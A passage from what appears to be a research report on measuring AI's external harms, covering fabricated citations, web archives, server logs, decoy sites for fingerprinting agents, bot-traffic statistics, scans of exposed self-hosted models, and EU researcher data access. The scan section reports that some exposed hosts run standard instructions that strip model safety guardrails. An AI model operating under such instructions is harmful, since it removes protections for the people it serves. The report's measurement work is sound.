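The choice of text narrows the result further. The team judged each page by its longest paragraph, and dropped the page if that paragraph had fewer than 100 words or wasn't in English. The detector works better on longer texts, but the minimum length excludes short product descriptions, captions and many forum posts. Using only the longest paragraph can also misclassify mixed pages. If a shop owner writes six short paragraphs and asks a chatbot for one long introduction, the page counts as AI text.

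The study has not ruled out harms large enough to matter, but this does not show that the public is right about errors or style.

### Starting with the people affected

Dolezal and colleagues asked the public what it believed but chose the signals themselves. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027), a paper for a 2026 conference, proposes involving affected people from the start. The name stands for six stages: Contextualize, Identify, Represent, Compare, Learn and Extend.

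The running example is a school considering a chatbot. In the first stage, school leaders, teachers and the community describe their concerns, such as over-reliance. Evaluators turn this into a construct, namely that teachers and students may let the chatbot make decisions they should make themselves. They then design a test and run it with teachers from different schools. In the analysis, they use how often a teacher checks an AI-written quiz against the required learning outcomes as an observable sign of the construct. Finally, they discuss the results with the people who raised the concern and keep monitoring the effects on learning. Each stage produces a document that the next stage uses, so anyone can trace a measurement back to the original concern.

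A low rate of checking still needs interpreting. A teacher who checks one quiz in five may be careless, or may have learned that the quizzes are reliable. To tell which, evaluators would also need to know how many of the unchecked quizzes contained mistakes.

CIRCLE is useful for studying externalities because Schwartz and colleagues recommend recruiting people who do not use AI and giving their responses extra weight. But the school example is an illustration rather than a completed study, so there is no evidence yet that the process produces better measures. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the process is slower and more expensive than automated testing.

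The method would need adapting for the web, because a school has a head who can call a meeting and web readers have nobody in that role. A researcher could recruit a group with a shared problem. For example, home cooks who complain that recipe sites are "all the same" might mean that they can't find recipes anyone has tested. The researcher would then count recipes with evidence that somebody had cooked them, which embedding similarity doesn't measure.

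### A specification to copy

Fabricated references in research papers are a good harm to measure first, because a careful checker can usually tell whether a cited work exists. They hurt readers and reviewers who search for the cited work, and later authors who repeat the claim it was supposed to support.

Published figures can already help in planning a measurement. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study in *The Lancet* of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, which found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers from 2023 and one of every 277 from early 2026. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found that fields with more estimated AI use also had more fabricated references, with a correlation of 0.441 across subfields of a large preprint server. Comparing fields instead of months avoids the problem of shared trends, but fields also differ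 in ways other than AI use.

Candidate cases need to be checked by hand. In the computing-education literature, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started with 464 candidate references and confirmed only 30 as fabricated, so counting candidates would have given a total about 15 times too high. Those 30 came from 14 papers, one of which had seven. Counting affected papers instead of references prevents a single careless author from dominating the result.

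| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Concern | AI tools are putting invented references into medical research |
| Who bears the loss | Readers, reviewers and later authors who rely on the reference |
| Target quantity | Papers per 10,000 with at least one fabricated reference, beyond the number there would have been without AI tools |
| Unit | One published paper |
| Population | English-language research articles in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers |
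| Period | January to March 2027 |
| Comparison | Articles in the same journals from January to March 2022, before ChatGPT, with the same checks |
| Observable sign | Two people, working separately, can find no work matching the reference; misspelt titles and wrong dates don't count |
| Change that would matter | 20 more papers per 10,000, a threshold set before checking begins |
| Sample | 10,000 randomly chosen articles from each period |
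| Main assumption | Fabrication for other reasons, such as fraud without AI, stayed about the same |
| Left out | Real references that don't support the claim, and the time that readers lose |

At the early-2026 rate, a sample of 10,000 papers would contain about 36 with a fabricated reference (95% range roughly 24 to 48). That is precise enough to detect an increase of 20 from a low starting point. The threshold is a judgement, and a medical journal editor might reasonably set it lower.

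The count also gives a rough estimate of wasted time. If ten people each spend 15 minutes searching for the missing work in each affected paper, they spend 90 hours on 36 papers. The number of people and the time each spends are assumptions, but a survey of readers and reviewers could measure both.

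## Choosing where to observe

Researchers call the place from which they take a measurement a vantage point, and their choice of vantage point largely decides which harms they can find. A search for fabricated references can start in an archive of published papers, where the evidence remains for anyone to check. Evidence of other harms is more scattered. When an agent opens several thousand pages of a travel site to find one fare, the site's server records the requests, but no web archive does. A web archive may hold forty thousand near-identical pages about vacuum cleaners but no record of who read them.

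### Archives and crawls of the public web

A crawler is a program that saves a copy of a web page and follows its links to more pages. Some organisations have run crawlers for decades and kept the copies. These archives are the natural place to look for harm that accumulates, because researchers can compare recent pages with ones saved before ChatGPT. Someone who starts recording web traffic in 2026 can't compare it with traffic from 2021. Dolezal and colleagues used archived pages to estimate the amount of AI text, as did Visokay and colleagues.

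Archives contain little from private messages, phone apps or pages behind logins, and nothing from sites that block the archive's crawler. More sites may now be blocking it. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) describes how Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for many sites, began in 2025 to block AI training crawlers by default on domains new to its service. AI developers also train on public archives, so an owner who wants to keep a site out of training data has a reason to block an archive's crawler too.

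Refusals could bias an estimate of AI text in either direction. The archive will understate the growth of AI text if new sites are the most likely to be missing and also contain the most of it, but will overstate that growth if careful publishers are the ones who block crawlers. A researcher can get some idea of the problem by recording each month how many sites on a fixed list refuse crawlers.

### Panels of people who share their browsing

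In an archive, a page that nobody reads counts as much as one with a million readers. To measure exposure, researchers can recruit people who agree to install software that records the pages they open. Pew Research Center used this kind of data to estimate how many people visit search pages with AI summaries. It could hardly have made that estimate from an archive, because a search engine builds its results page when someone searches.

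Panels are particularly useful for studying displacement because they can record the search, the summary and whatever the person did next, including closing the tab. A recipe site that loses a visit this way has no record of the loss.

People who agree to share their browsing may differ from those who refuse, and software on a laptop doesn't record what its owner does on a phone. Panels are also too small to detect rare harms reliably. Suppose one person in 10,000 comes across a fake sexual image of themselves in a given year. A panel of 1,000 people would have about a 90% chance of including no one who did.

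Some AI agents now work inside the user's own browser, so the recording software may attribute the agent's page views to the person. Unless the researcher can separate the agent's page views from the person's, a study of exposure will include pages that no human saw.

### A site's own server logs

A web server's log is the closest place to observe the load that crawlers and agents put on a site. The server can log each request for a page or picture, usually recording the time, the requester's network address, the file, the size of the reply and the name the program gives. The site owner can then add up these entries to see how much load the programs cause.

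Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, has explained why a request from a bot (any automated visitor) can cost more to serve than one from a person. Its slides from 2025 describe a network of two primary data centres and five caching centres that serves about 25 billion page views a month. A cache holds copies of recently requested pages, so it can often serve human readers, who tend to want the same pages. Crawlers open any address they find, including obscure ones, so the cache has to pass more of their requests to a primary data centre.

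EMARKETER's *Web crawlers are draining Wikipedia's resources and infrastructure capacity* reports that bots account for a disproportionate 65% of Wikimedia's most expensive traffic. It also reports that the bandwidth Wikimedia uses for multimedia downloads has grown by 50% since January 2024, and links the increase to crawlers collecting training data.

Bots can make a small share of a site's requests but a large share of those that its cache can't answer, which cost more to serve. Suppose people make 900 requests and the cache answers 95% of them, while bots make 100 and the cache answers 20%. The primary data centre then receives 45 requests from people and 80 from bots, so bots make 10% of all requests but 64% of those that reach the data centre. Many sites pay another company to run their cache, so their own server logs contain only the requests that the cache couldn't answer. A researcher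 using such a log in this example would conclude that bots made up 64% of the traffic.

The monetary cost of bot traffic is how much a site's server bill would fall if the bots stopped coming, plus any harm to readers when the site slows down. If bots make half of the requests to a server that costs £1,000 a month, their proportional share of the bill is £500. But they add only £400 if the site could manage with a £600 server without them, and nothing to this month's bill if it would need the same server anyway.

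The companies responsible sometimes pay part of the cost. Wikimedia has made paid-access deals with Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others. *Mining the commons* says these deals can be read narrowly as cost recovery, but finds them uncomfortably close to fencing off a shared resource. Any part of the traffic's cost that the payments cover is no longer an externality, so a study should subtract it.

Logs are much less reliable for identifying visitors. The log records whatever name the visiting program supplies, and an agent working in someone's browser at home uses an ordinary household connection. To learn how such agents appear to a website, researchers have to observe some whose identity they already know.

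### Decoy sites with known visitors

A decoy site is a website that researchers build to study its visitors. They send people and agents to it, record what each one does, and train a classifier to tell the two apart. Unlike the operator of an ordinary website, the researchers know whether a person or an agent made each visit, and they use this ground truth to check the classifier's answers.

Three studies used different methods to establish who made each visit. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) gave every visitor a private copy of the site at a random address and returned an error to anyone who requested a different address. The visitors booked a flight, went shopping and wrote in a forum. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used a live site with small puzzles, such as a button that appears only when the pointer is over a panel, and matched visits to agents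 by when each run was launched. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) put a new code on the page at every visit and had agents send it back in a form.

All three looked for a fingerprint, meaning a combination of traits that distinguishes one kind of visitor from another. Some traits come from the connection, such as the network address and how the browser sets up encryption. Others come from the browser, such as its screen size and fonts. Wang and colleagues also recorded behaviour on the page, as did Kang and colleagues.

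| Study | Known visitors | Result with one type of signal | Result with all signals | Evidence beyond the original set-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | 7 agents with 1,000 runs each; 56 students | F1 of 0.82 for browser traits and 0.999 for behaviour | F1 of 1.00 | On a task left out of training, F1 of 0.63–0.80 for behaviour and 0.93–0.97 for all signals |
| Kang and colleagues | 6 agents with 30 runs each; 3 conventional crawlers; 30 people | 77% accuracy for encryption, 82% for request headers, 86% for timing and 100% for behaviour | 100% accuracy | No test on later versions of the agents |
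| Fayolle and colleagues | 6 agents and several older automation tools; 40 visits by the researchers themselves | 45% accuracy for encryption, 60% for network address and 93% for browser traits | 99.3% accuracy | No clear match to the studied agents among uninvited visitors |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the classifier finds most members of a group and is usually right when it assigns a visitor to that group.

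Behaviour was the most informative signal in both studies that recorded it. People typed more slowly and much less regularly than agents, and they moved the pointer continuously across the page. Agents also differed from one another in how they typed and scrolled. Connection traits were less informative because different agents may use the same browser software. Kang and colleagues found that the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents were almost identical at the network level but completely distinguishable by behaviour.

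An ordinary server log records addresses and request headers (the details a browser sends with each request) but not pointer movements, so a researcher with last year's logs can't expect the near-perfect results. The lower scores somewhat understate how well a researcher could count agents, because these classifiers had to name the particular tool, and confusing one agent with another doesn't change the total. However, Fayolle and colleagues had the most difficulty with agents running on the user's own computer, which share the user's address and much of the user's browser set-up. These agents are also the most easily confused with people.

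The perfect scores come from tests on small and unusual groups of people. By the rule of three, a classifier that makes no mistakes on 30 people could still misclassify up to about 10% of people in general. At a 10% error rate, a site with 10,000 human visits and 100 agent visits a day would mislabel 1,000 human visits and count about eleven times as many agent visits as it received. The 30 people in that study also used the researchers' laptop, which protected their privacy but made them look more alike than 30 people on their own computers would. Wang and colleagues' participants used their own computers, but all were undergraduates at one university.

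Accuracy would probably be lower elsewhere. When Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, it did much worse using behaviour alone, although adding browser traits recovered most of the loss. Their classifier also has to choose from a fixed list, so it can't identify an unfamiliar agent as a new type. Kang and colleagues warn that accuracy may decline as agents change.

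Fayolle and colleagues left their sites open to uninvited visitors between January and May 2026, except during the weeks when they were running their own tests. The visitors were mostly simple scraping programs, search and AI crawlers, and security scanners. None clearly matched any of the six agents, but this is weak evidence about how common those agents are, because people send agents to websites to get something done and had no reason to send one to an obscure page that displayed a clock. Decoy sites are therefore a poor way to count agents, though they are good for learning to recognise them. To get a count, a researcher could run the classifier on a busy site and, with the owner's permission, send some known agents among the real customers to see how many it detects.

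### Traffic across many sites

A content-delivery network is a company that stores copies of other organisations' web pages around the world and answers requests for them. Because it handles traffic for many sites, it can show whether what happens at one site is typical. Cloudflare is among the largest, and Fayolle and colleagues cite an estimate that 22.7% of websites used it in May 2026.

Two figures for bot traffic, both from Cloudflare data, differ mainly because one counts only requests for web pages and the other counts requests of every kind. Bots made 57.5% of page requests in June, according to Fortune (2026), and 35.49% of all requests in the third quarter, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026). When a person opens a page, the browser also requests pictures, fonts and scripts, many of which a crawler can ignore. If each human page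 view generated about two and a half times as many requests as a bot's, a 57.5% share of page requests would become a 35% share of all requests. A special report on data from Cloudflare Radar, the company's public statistics service, shows the same gap. In the first quarter of 2026, bots made up 30.5% of all traffic but over half of page requests.

Such figures are easy to repeat with the wrong denominator. The Decoder's *Cloudflare CEO says the web's future is "pay to crawl"* gives 57.4% as the share of all requests worldwide, but the figure probably covers only page requests. Wang and colleagues' paper uses 38.7% first as the share of the top million websites that AI bots visited in 2024, then as AI bots' share of all web traffic, citing the same Cloudflare post both times. The first reading is much more plausible, because the paper also puts AI bots at 8.7% of page traffic in 2025.

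Most bot traffic doesn't come from AI crawlers, so a headline that bots outnumber people online doesn't mean that AI systems do. Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Traffic Worldwide* defines bot traffic as any non-human traffic, which includes search engines and programs that check whether a site is working. The special report puts AI crawlers at 21.8% of bot traffic in the first quarter of 2026, up from 17.5% in the previous quarter.

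Growth rates need similar care, because traffic can grow quickly and still be a small share of the total. According to HUMAN, a security company cited by Fortune, traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, to about 80 times its earlier level. If such agents had made one in every 100,000 visits, they would now make about 80 in every 100,000, which is still less than 0.1%. Crawlers collecting training data remain much more common, at 67.5% of the AI traffic that HUMAN measured.

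Cloudflare, HUMAN and Thales all sell protection against bots, so they benefit when website owners worry about bots. Outsiders can't check how these companies classified each request. Thales estimated the bot share at 53%. Cloudflare also offers a system through which sites can charge AI crawlers for access. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, told readers that the data was still rough while predicting a web in which crawlers pay.

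Cloudflare's figures for the bot share of traffic may be too low. Wang and colleagues switched on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots on their decoy site, and six of the seven agents still completed their tasks. The one that Cloudflare fully blocked is listed in its directory of verified bots, so it probably identified itself. Cloudflare may use better methods for its statistics than for its free product, but if the methods are similar, it is counting some agents as people.

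Data from a network company such as Cloudflare is best for following trends in crawler and agent traffic across many sites. But Cloudflare's customers aren't a random sample of the web, and the traffic totals don't include the harm to each site. Ten thousand requests may do more harm to a museum with one old server than ten million do to an airline.

### Scanning for models that people run themselves

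Internet-wide scanning looks for machines, whereas the vantage points so far involve web pages or visits to them. The scanner sends a short message to a very large number of network addresses and records which ones reply and what software they appear to be running. Security researchers have long used scans to find badly protected computers, and the same method can find some of the open-weight models that developers can't monitor.

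When someone uses a model through a company's service, the company receives the request and can log it. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it offline, without sending the developer any prompts or answers. Other people can copy the model's files, modify them or build them into a product. The developer may be able to count downloads from its own page, but that count doesn't measure use, because a single download can produce anywhere from zero to a million answers.

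SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a scan that the security research group ran with Censys, a company that maps the internet, to find machines running Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models. Over 293 days, they recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts (machines that answered) in 130 countries. Ollama normally accepts connections only from the computer it is running on, but a small change to its settings opens it to the internet (The Hacker News, 2026). The scan found only machines with that change. It missed people who keep the normal settings, so the number of people running their own models must be larger.

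The total is also a poor guide to how many machines are open at any one time. About 36% of the hosts appeared only once and contributed less than 1% of observations, while about 13% appeared more than 100 times and produced nearly 76%. Censys' *Ollama Drama* counted about 21,100 hosts on a single day in September 2025, roughly an eighth of the number found over 293 days. If the longer scan identified hosts by network address, it may also have counted some machines several times, because home connections often change address. The number of machines open today is a different target quantity from the number open at some point this year, and it is more relevant to someone estimating how much computing power an attacker could use now.

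Scanning is most relevant to misuse. Just over 48% of the hosts advertised that their models could call tools, which may let them run code or connect to other systems. A stranger who finds an open host can use it to write spam at the owner's expense, which harms the owner as well as the recipients. SentinelLABS also found at least 201 hosts with standard instructions that remove a model's safety guardrails. There may be more, since the scan could read only the instructions that a host revealed.

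However, a reachable machine only shows that misuse is possible. The scan didn't record what people asked the models to do, and many of the owners may be hobbyists who made a mistake in the settings. The owners are also hard to identify. SentinelLABS couldn't determine the type of network for 16% to 19% of the data, depending on the classification method.

### Pairing vantage points

The best place to start observing is usually where the loss occurs, or as close to it as the researcher can get. The researcher can then add a second observation point to cover what the first shows least well.

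| Route to harm | First vantage point | Second vantage point | What the second adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many acceptable outputs accumulate | Web archive or crawl | Browsing panel | Whether people actually open the pages |
| Someone misuses or reacts to an output | Crawl of places where the result would appear, such as a software registry | Internet-wide scan for self-hosted models | How much capacity for misuse lies outside developers' logs |
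| An answer displaces a visit | Browsing panel | Server logs of the affected sites | The total fall in visits, including from people unlike the panel's members |
| An agent's actions impose a cost | Server logs of the affected sites | Decoy site | How many agents the site is mistaking for people |

Misuse is the hardest to cover because crawls and scans find little of what happens in private. Incident reports can add cases that both miss.

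For agents, traffic data from a content-delivery network covers far more sites than a decoy, so it is valuable for judging whether one site is typical. But it is a weaker second source than a decoy if the network company and the site both rely on addresses and headers, because both will mistake the same agents for people and their agreement will prove very little. Similarly, Bestvater and colleagues and Visokay and colleagues estimated AI text with the same archive and the same main detector, so even if their figures had matched, they could have shared any error in the archive or the detector. A panel would have different weaknesses, so agreement with it would be better evidence.

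Two independent views can help estimate what both missed. Suppose one scan finds 20,000 open machines and another finds 18,000, with 12,000 on both lists. The first scan found two-thirds of the machines on the second list. If it found two-thirds of all machines, there are 30,000 in total, and 4,000 are on neither list. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations.

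The calculation is valid only if the lists are independent. Both scans are more likely to find machines that are always switched on, like the small core that produced most of SentinelLABS's observations. The lists will therefore overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate of 30,000 will be too low. A list compiled from a different kind of source, such as spam complaints to internet providers, would probably share less of that bias.

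## Getting access to the data

Someone controls access to almost every source of data on this harm. A social media platform holds its posts and the records of how many people saw them, an AI developer holds its usage logs, and a website's owner decides which crawlers may copy its pages. A researcher who is refused access can usually find a lawful alternative, but it tends to take longer or cover fewer people.

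### Platforms that closed their doors

Researchers used to collect social media posts through an API, which lets one program request data from another in bulk. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, reports that X (then Twitter) withdrew its free API for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, the following year. X now charges high fees for access, and Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, call TikTok's research API "mysteriously incomplete and buggy". The timing was bad for anyone studying AI, because any team that had been counting posts with one of the withdrawn tools since 2021 lost it soon after ChatGPT came out.

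Researchers can still scrape a platform, which means using a program to copy public posts from its pages, but terms of service often forbid this. The risks range from a closed account to a lawsuit. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political adverts through a browser extension that volunteers had installed. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, partly over scraping. A US judge dismissed the case the next year, and X appealed. Even a successful defence may cost more than a small team can afford.

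Data donation avoids scraping. EU privacy law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and volunteers can pass their copies to a researcher. Recruiting enough volunteers is slow, and they may differ from people who refuse, as members of browsing panels do. The copies can also contain messages from friends who never agreed to take part.

### What EU law offers researchers

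Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal claim to data from the largest platforms and search engines. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) explains that the Act's strictest rules apply to services that at least 10% of the EU population, or about 45 million people, use each month. These services must also assess "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal content and harm to human rights, elections, public health and children.

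Researchers who want public data, such as visible posts, apply directly to the platform under Article 40(12) and don't need a university position. X rejects about three-quarters of these applications, while TikTok approves about three-quarters, according to media scholar Bruns's notes from a conference talk. Some platforms also demand information that the law doesn't require.

Article 40(4) covers data that isn't public. This could include posts that users reported, the platform's labels for problematic content, and data from its experiments with new features. The experiments would be especially valuable, because a platform that shows AI summaries to a random half of its users has already created a comparison group.

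Only a vetted researcher can get this data. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, lists seven conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, and show that they can keep the data secure and confidential. They must also need the specific data and time period they request, study systemic risk in the EU or the measures against it, and promise to publish their results free of charge. They don't have to live in the EU.

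The systemic risk condition excludes some harm to outsiders. Fake sexual images of real people clearly qualify, since the listed risks include illegal content and gender-based violence. A news site's lost visits may qualify as a threat to media pluralism, but a travel site's higher server bill probably doesn't qualify.

### How a request proceeds, and what requests have yielded

The delegated act, a law the European Commission adopted in 2025 to supplement the Act, sets out the procedure and creates an online portal for applications. Each EU country has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. Researchers can apply to the coordinator in their own country, which gives an initial opinion, or directly to the one in the country where the platform is based, which makes the decision. For most large platforms, that country is Ireland.

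The decision takes about 80 working days, or 16 weeks. If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data. According to the law firm Matheson's guide, *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, the platform may then ask for amendments, and the dispute may go to mediation before the two sides sign agreements. A researcher who breaks the terms can lose access at any time. Google wants vetted researchers to work inside its own data room and accept its terms of service, so they should check beforehand which results they may take out.

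Goanta and Iamnitchi applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. Romania's 2024 presidential election had prompted them to study paid political content on TikTok. The Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026, finding that they had failed five of the seven conditions. They worked full time at two universities but could not prove that they were researchers, because their documents were not in English or Irish, the only official languages the regulator accepts.

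Goanta and Iamnitchi applied to the Dutch coordinator and expected Dutch administrative law to govern the procedure. They learned that the Dutch assessment was only a non-binding opinion and that Irish law governed the whole procedure. They advise treating the application as a legal case that a university brings, and involving the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. A team at two universities also needs a contract that settles who is liable if data leaks, and a team studying two platforms has to apply twice.

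Researchers had submitted 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, some about AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The next day, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that no researcher had obtained access yet. On 16 September, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) noted from a talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS that coordinators still hadn't approved any applications.

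One pending request, from the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, would help to measure displacement. In the portal's first week, the group asked for data on how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stay to read the AI summary. An article from early September 2026 says AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access for this research, but that conflicts with Weller's account, and the article is probably referring to the request. Anyone who has to report within a year should not depend on Article 40(4).

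### Enforcement against platforms

So far the Commission has enforced the duty to share public data. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the Act. Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* lists three breaches, one of which was that X's terms barred researchers from scraping public information and its application process created further obstacles. In the EU, a platform's terms therefore do not always determine whether scraping is allowed, at least for researchers who meet the conditions for access to public data.

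But enforcement is slow. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026) reported that the Commission accepted X's compliance plan in July 2026 and gave the company six months to carry it out. That puts the deadline in January 2027, more than three years after the Commission opened its investigation. X also wants to overturn the fine, and the US government will join its case, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

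In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Meta disputed this. TikTok told TechInformed that it had given almost 1,000 research teams access, and that loosening its safeguards would put the Digital Services Act "in direct tension" with EU privacy law.

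### A chatbot comes under the Act

The Commission has designated one chatbot, ChatGPT. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* reports that the Commission classified it as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, bringing the number of designated services to 28. The duties apply from January 2027. A researcher who applies for non-public data that month can't expect a decision before about May.

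The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that most people use ChatGPT in other ways, and that whether the Act will cover ordinary chat is still undecided. They see a case for treating chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Until the Commission or a court settles this, a request about search has the best chance of succeeding. A researcher could ask how many outside pages ChatGPT opens each day and how often users click on a source it cites. Together, these totals would help measure the load ChatGPT puts on websites and the visits they lose.

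The public-data route will provide much less data, because it covers only what is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, and most conversations are private. The designation also does not cover companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models, or people who run open-weight models at home.

### Logs held by AI developers

Outside the EU, and for every other chatbot, access to usage logs depends mainly on what the developer chooses to share. Stein and colleagues propose that governments start by requesting a few totals: how much people use a model, broken down by sector, place and purpose, and how often applications give it tools such as a web browser. They note that figures by sector or region could reveal gaps in the market to competitors. Publishing the figures as broad ranges, after a delay of a few months, would reduce that risk.

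Governments could ask companies to share data or require it by law. Voluntary schemes are quicker to set up, but the companies that share the most may not be typical. Stein and colleagues offer two British precedents from outside AI. Payment companies already send aggregated data to the Office for National Statistics, and a 2017 law lets that office compel businesses to answer surveys. The UK and US governments have made voluntary agreements with AI developers to test models before release, and Stein and colleagues suggest extending these agreements to data from after release.

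Tanjaya and Pratt describe four sharing practices and reviewed how far companies had adopted them.

| Practice | What a company would share | What the review found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usage information | Use by country, sector and purpose, and activity logs for trusted outsiders | Little sharing, with Anthropic's reports as an early exception |
| Research on societal impact | Data and funding for studies of jobs, the environment and AI-made content | Universities and civil society lead the work on jobs and the environment |
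| Incidents and policy violations | Summaries of what went wrong and how the company responded | Companies monitor for abuse but share few summaries |
| User feedback | Summaries of complaints and what the company did about them | Most companies collect feedback but don't typically publish summaries |

Companies have published more summaries of usage since then, but an outsider can't check them against the logs or ask a different question.

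When companies won't share their logs, researchers can collect conversations from users instead. WildChat gave people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to have their conversations collected, and gathered about a million. However, these users may ask for different things than paying customers do, and a propagandist would have little reason to take part.

Researchers can also test a model themselves, although this may break the developer's terms. A researcher checking how often a model invents software packages may send it thousands of odd requests, which an automated monitor could flag as an attack. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test models in good faith. Tanjaya and Pratt likewise recommend that companies explore legal safe harbours. Such a promise would protect researchers who run tests,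 but it wouldn't give them access to any logs.

### Websites that refuse crawlers

A site's owner can publish a file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers may visit which pages, but crawlers can ignore it. *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, a paper from the 2025 Internet Measurement Conference, used one institution's server logs to track 130 bots that identified themselves. Over 40 days, the team changed the file's instructions and observed how the bots responded. The bots were less likely to comply with stricter instructions, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file.

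The file therefore works best against crawlers whose operators respect it, which ought to include researchers and archives. A site owner who blocks all crawlers to keep out AI companies may lose the archive's copy of the site, while many AI crawlers still visit it.

The absence of a ban doesn't prove consent either. *Somesite I Used to Crawl*, from the same conference, surveyed 203 professional artists and found strong demand for tools like robots.txt, but many artists lacked the technical knowledge to use them or had no control over the relevant settings. Blocking by a network company gave stronger protection but also had limits. A crawler blocked this way may receive an error or a CAPTCHA instead of the article, and careless researchers could save that text as if it were the page.

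Websites have begun to restrict web archives. Reddit said in August 2025 that it would limit the Internet Archive to Reddit's home page, and Nieman Lab reported in January 2026 that *The New York Times* was blocking the archive's crawlers and *The Guardian* had restricted its access. They feared that AI companies would take their material from the archive's copies. If an archive also removes old pages at a site owner's request, researchers can no longer compare the site's current pages with those from before ChatGPT.

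EU copyright law allows research organisations to copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, and a contract can't take that right away. A university with a newspaper subscription can therefore analyse the articles even if the publisher's terms forbid it. Privacy law still applies, and the publisher is still allowed to protect its servers. Negotiating access with each publisher also takes time, so this approach suits a study of fifty newspapers better than one of fifty thousand sites.

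### How refusals distort an estimate

The most actively maintained sites seem more likely to refuse access. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) examined robots.txt files for the sources of C4, a large collection of web text used to train AI models. Site owners had fully restricted about 5% of all the text in C4, but at least 28% of the text from its most actively maintained and important sources. These restrictions apply to AI crawlers, but some of the same owners may also block archives.

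Suppose the web has 1,000 pages. Careful publishers own 400, of which 5% (20 pages) are AI text, and everyone else owns 600, of which 40% (240 pages) are. The true share is 26%. Now suppose half of the careful publishers' pages and a tenth of the others are closed to the archive:

| | Pages on the web | AI pages on the web | Pages in the archive | AI pages in the archive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
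| Careful publishers | 400 | 20 | 200 | 10 |
| Everyone else | 600 | 240 | 540 | 216 |
| Total | 1,000 | 260 (26.0%) | 740 | 226 (30.5%) |

The archive overstates the share of AI text by 4.5 percentage points. A larger sample from the archive wouldn't correct this, because it would still lack the missing pages. The error can also create a false trend. If nobody refused in 2023 and this many did in 2026, the share of AI text in the archive would rise from 26.0% to 30.5% even if the web hadn't changed.

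The error equals the covariance between a page's chance of being in the archive and its chance of being AI text, divided by the average chance of being in the archive. If refusal is unrelated to AI text, the covariance and the error are both zero. If sites full of AI text refuse more often, the error is negative.

A researcher who knows nothing about the 260 missing pages can still set limits on the true share of AI text. The share is 22.6% if all the missing pages are human-written and 48.6% if all are AI text. A small random sample of the missing pages narrows this range a good deal. If the researcher obtains 100 of them, with permission or through a subscription, about 13 should be AI text. Applying that 13% to all 260 brings the estimate back to about 26%.

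### Reasons to refuse

Some refusals protect people who have no say in the research. A platform's data can reveal someone's illness or politics, and chatbot logs can be even more personal. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic used a quiz app to collect data on up to 87 million Facebook users and passed it to a political consultancy. That case makes the EU's conditions on commercial interests and security easier to understand. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept that such sensitive data needs strict safeguards.

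Platforms weaken their own case when they sell similar data, as Weller pointed out in the talk that Bruns attended. And if a strict confidentiality contract forbids a team from sharing the data, nobody else can rerun the analysis, and reviewers must take more on trust.

Security is a reason to leave some details out of published results. Stein and colleagues warn that information about incidents and misuse could help attackers. A study can, for example, report the number of exposed machines running open models without publishing their addresses.

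Research crawlers also put load on websites, which is the kind of harm this research tries to measure. Copying 50,000 pages from one small site at ten pages a second takes 83 minutes and could slow the site for its readers. At one page every ten seconds, the same job takes almost six days but adds very little load at any moment. Taking one page from each of 50,000 sites spreads the load further, and using archived copies adds none to the original sites.

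### A checklist for an access plan

1. Write down the least data that would answer the question. A daily total may be enough, and it is much easier to obtain than individual posts or conversations.
2. Look for an existing archive or public dataset before asking for anything private. The Irish regulator expects applicants to consider public data first.
3. For each holder, find out which country's law applies, who decides, and which languages they accept.
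4. Ask the university's legal and data protection officers about terms of service, copyright and personal data before collecting anything. Get their answers in writing.
5. Put a contact address in the crawler's name, obey robots.txt unless the lawyers have cleared an exception, and set a limit on requests to each site.
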